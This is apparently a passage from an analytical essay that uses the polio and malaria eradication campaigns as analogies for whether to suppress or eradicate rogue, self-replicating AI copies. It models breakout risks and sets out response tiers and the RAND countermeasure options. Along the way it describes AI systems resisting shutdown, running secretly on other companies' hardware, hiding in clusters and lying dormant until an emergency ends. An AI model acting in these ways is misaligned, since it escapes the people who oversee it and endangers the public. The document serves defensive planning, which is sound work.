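Polio eradication beat control on both costs and cases, even if finishing it took several billion dollars more. Thompson told the Harvard Gazette (*Eradicating polio better option than control*, 2007) that control meant "high costs and low cases forever or low costs and high cases forever". Arita and colleagues had set a target of 500 cases, lower than the 1,500 in the model, so reaching and holding it would probably have been expensive too.

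The worst policy in the model was to waver between cutting vaccination and restoring it. As cases fall, each remaining case costs more to prevent, so the program looks like poor value and donors cut back. Even a small reduction in vaccination can then lead to a large outbreak, which costs more to stop than the cut saved. A program that repeats this cycle costs more in total, has many more cases and never eradicates the disease.

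Twenty years later, both sides have been partly right. *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* reports that many people in 2006 doubted India could stop polio. India did so in 2011, as Bahl, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *Global Polio Eradication* (2018). Worldwide, wild cases have been far below 500 a year for most of the past decade. But polio is still not gone, and Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens's conclusion depended on eradication being achievable.

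The expected payoff has also shrunk. According to *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling*, economists once expected net benefits of $40 to $50 billion for 2010 to 2029. A 2015 analysis put them at about $16 billion for 2013 to 2052. The periods and price levels differ, but a delay this long postpones the savings while the spending continues.

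Donors are now cutting funding for polio eradication, which is a mistake according to the model. The program cut its 2026 budget by 30% and has a funding gap of $1.7 billion up to 2029, according to a Reuters report of October 2025. In a statement on Britain's decision to end its funding, GPEI, the partnership that runs the program, says that it has scaled back surveillance and outbreak response. It also warns that a resurgence would cost far more than completing eradication, though it has an obvious interest in saying so because it depends on donors.

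The last copies of a rogue AI would be the most expensive to find, so defenders would be tempted to stop funding the search before it was finished. Those who doubted they could fund the final stage might do better to choose suppression from the start and fund it properly.

### A small chance of a very large loss

Surviving copies also do damage, which makes eradication more valuable. If their everyday theft and destruction adds up to $500 million a year, ending it forever is worth $12.5 billion at 4% interest. The risk of a rare disaster is harder to value, because the record of past damage may not include one.

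If the escape hazard, the yearly chance of a breakout, is a constant h, the chance of at least one breakout in T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Over 30 years, that is 26% if h is 1% and 3% if h is 0.1%.

Two invented populations show how much this matters. A breakout costs $1 trillion in both cases.

| Population | Everyday damage per year | Escape hazard per year | Expected total loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
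| 10,000 weak copies on household devices | $1 billion | 0.01% | $1.1 billion |
| 100 capable copies in data centers | $10 million | 1% | $10 billion |

The second population has a hundredth as many copies as the first and does a hundredth of the everyday damage, but the expected loss from it is nine times as large. Defenders who ranked threats by reported damage would wrongly prioritize the first.

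The number of copies that people can tolerate depends on how dangerous each copy is. If a government accepts a 0.1% risk of a breakout each year and each copy contributes 1 in 100,000, it can tolerate 100 copies. If a new model makes each copy ten times as likely to cause a breakout, the limit drops to ten, even if the everyday damage hasn't changed. This assumes that copies add to the risk independently. If they can work together, the risk might jump once the population passes a certain size.

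The hazard may also rise as models improve. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, the chance of a breakout within seven years is 12%, compared with 0.7% if it stays constant.

Defenders could not measure a hazard this small by waiting for breakouts. At a hazard of 1% a year, ten years would pass without a breakout 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that a constant hazard was below 0.1% a year, defenders would need about 3,000 years without a breakout. They would have to estimate the hazard indirectly, for example by testing what captured copies can do, and such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

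Eradicating the current population would remove only part of the hazard. If half of a 1% annual hazard comes from existing copies and half from future releases, eradication lowers the 30-year chance of a breakout from 26% to 14%. That reduction could be worth a great deal, but the money might do more good if spent on preventing releases or protecting the systems that a breakout would threaten.

### Whether people could regain control

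The harm from a breakout depends on whether people could recover from it, and experts disagree about that. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, told Ortutay that an AI could arrange to run on another company's hardware, either by paying or without the owner noticing. He said its developer could then no longer switch it off. Recovery would also be hard if METR is right that defenders could not practically find hidden clusters.

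John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that such a takeover is "completely unrealistic" for now because few computers in the world can host the smartest models, which need massive data centers. He would worry more if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. The Palisade experiment provides some evidence of this for models that need only one or two GPUs, although its targets were deliberately easy. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, attributes the Hugging Face incident to negligence rather than to an extremely capable AI.

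These views conflict less in practice than they seem to. If early rogue agents are weak and depend on a few data centers, the danger of leaving some running is small, but removing them all is about as easy as it will ever be. People who expect shutdown to become impossible have an even stronger reason to act early. People disagree mainly about how much disruption to accept if the easy methods fail.

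Gruetzemacher builds his response plan around this question. He uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly or ...". People need a response plan for the extremely costly cases, but they have to prepare in advance for the impossible ones, because no response can help once those happen. The preparation aims to make recovery possible, even if it is still extremely costly. For example, engineers could give power stations shutdown controls that only people on site can operate.

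He distinguishes four situations involving AIs that resist control, based on how capable and how entrenched the AI is. A "nuisance rogue" resists shutdown but is neither very capable nor widespread. A capable AI that has just escaped depends on a few identifiable computers for a short time, and this is when defenders have their best chance. An "ARA swarm" consists of many unsophisticated self-replicating agents on cloud servers and household devices, which together are hard to eradicate. The worst case is an AI that is both highly capable and deeply entrenched.

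He matches the response to the severity of the incident.

| Class | Measures against a hostile AI | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AIs against it | One data center at most |
| 1 | Cutting networks and access to computing power, with other countries' help | Cloud regions or national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Food, water and medical care for billions of people |

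In this plan, defenders first contain the AI and destroy it later. Until then, "survival in a contained state is permissible", as long as the AI can't operate freely. Gruetzemacher adds that a dormant copy could wait for news that the emergency was over. Keeping the containment measures in place forever would be safe, but he doubts that people would accept them unless the damage had been close to existential.

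The burden of containment therefore limits how long suppression can last. Monitoring and isolating a few systems could go on for decades, but a country could not stay cut off from the internet for that long, so after a Class 1 or Class 2 incident, suppression would only provide time to find the remaining copies.

Some people assume that drastic measures would still be available if suppression failed. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, examined three that the United States might carry out alone against a catastrophic AI that had spread around the world:

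- **Nuclear explosions in space** would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for an attack.
- **A global internet shutdown** would slow the AI's spread and coordination. But the internet has many alternative routes, so a shutdown would probably be incomplete, and it would disrupt essential services.
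- **Specialized AI tools** could hunt the rogue AI or crowd it out by using up computing power. Nobody knows whether they would work, and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments need to plan together before a crisis. He does not examine smaller measures, such as cutting power to individual data centers, which might be enough against a weaker population. Still, his findings are a serious problem for any plan to tolerate rogue AI now and eradicate it by force if it becomes dangerous, because by then force might not work.

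### Goals in between

Defenders can choose different goals for different rogue AIs or in different places. For example, they could try to eliminate the most capable lineages and suppress the rest. The polio program has done something similar. A global commission certified type 2 poliovirus as eradicated in 2015, while type 1 was still spreading (Patel and Cochi, 2017, *Addressing the Challenges and Opportunities of the Polio Endgame*).

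Removing only the most dangerous lineages makes sense if a few lineages account for most of the risk of a breakout. If 5% of the copies contribute 90% of a 1% annual risk, removing just those copies lowers it to 0.1%, and the chance of a breakout over 30 years drops from 26% to 3%. Defenders would need to know which copies were capable, though, and a weak lineage could become dangerous by switching to a better model.

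Another option is to clear rogue AI from particular networks. The Americas eliminated polio by 1994, decades before anyone could hope to eradicate it worldwide, and every child born there since has benefited. A group of cloud companies could similarly clear its own data centers and keep them clear. This would not require the consent of the least cooperative country, and it would deny the remaining copies the hardware they need most. Power companies and hospitals could do the same with their own systems, but they would have to guard them permanently.

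Defenders could also suppress rogue AI now and eradicate it later, when they have better tools. Health officials ended up doing this with malaria. WHO began an eradication campaign in 1955 and suspended it in 1969. The campaign had cleared the disease from many countries, but WHO found that it could not do the same in Africa. In 2020 its advisers supported the goal of a malaria-free world but recommended concentrating on control for now. Even in their most optimistic projections with existing tools, Africa would still have 11 million cases in 2050. But a commission set up by *The Lancet*, a medical journal, thought eradication by 2050 was achievable.

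Winter and Moss call a goal aspirational when it can attract support before the means to achieve it exist. A pragmatic goal comes with the tools, the conditions and a deadline. They also warn that waiting can make the goal harder to achieve. For example, the number of older people without immunity to measles may grow.

Waiting five years at a constant annual hazard of 1% carries about a 5% chance of a breakout. That may be reasonable if defenders expect much better detection tools within that time and the population isn't growing or becoming more capable. Waiting would be unwise against a lineage that doubles every few days or upgrades with each new model. To avoid postponing eradication indefinitely, defenders could agree in advance on what would trigger an attempt, as Arita and colleagues did for the opposite decision with their 500 cases in ten countries. One trigger might be a test in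 which searchers find nearly all planted copies, including well-hidden ones. Another might be the first sign that the surviving copies are gaining new abilities, in which case defenders would have to act even if their tools weren't ready.
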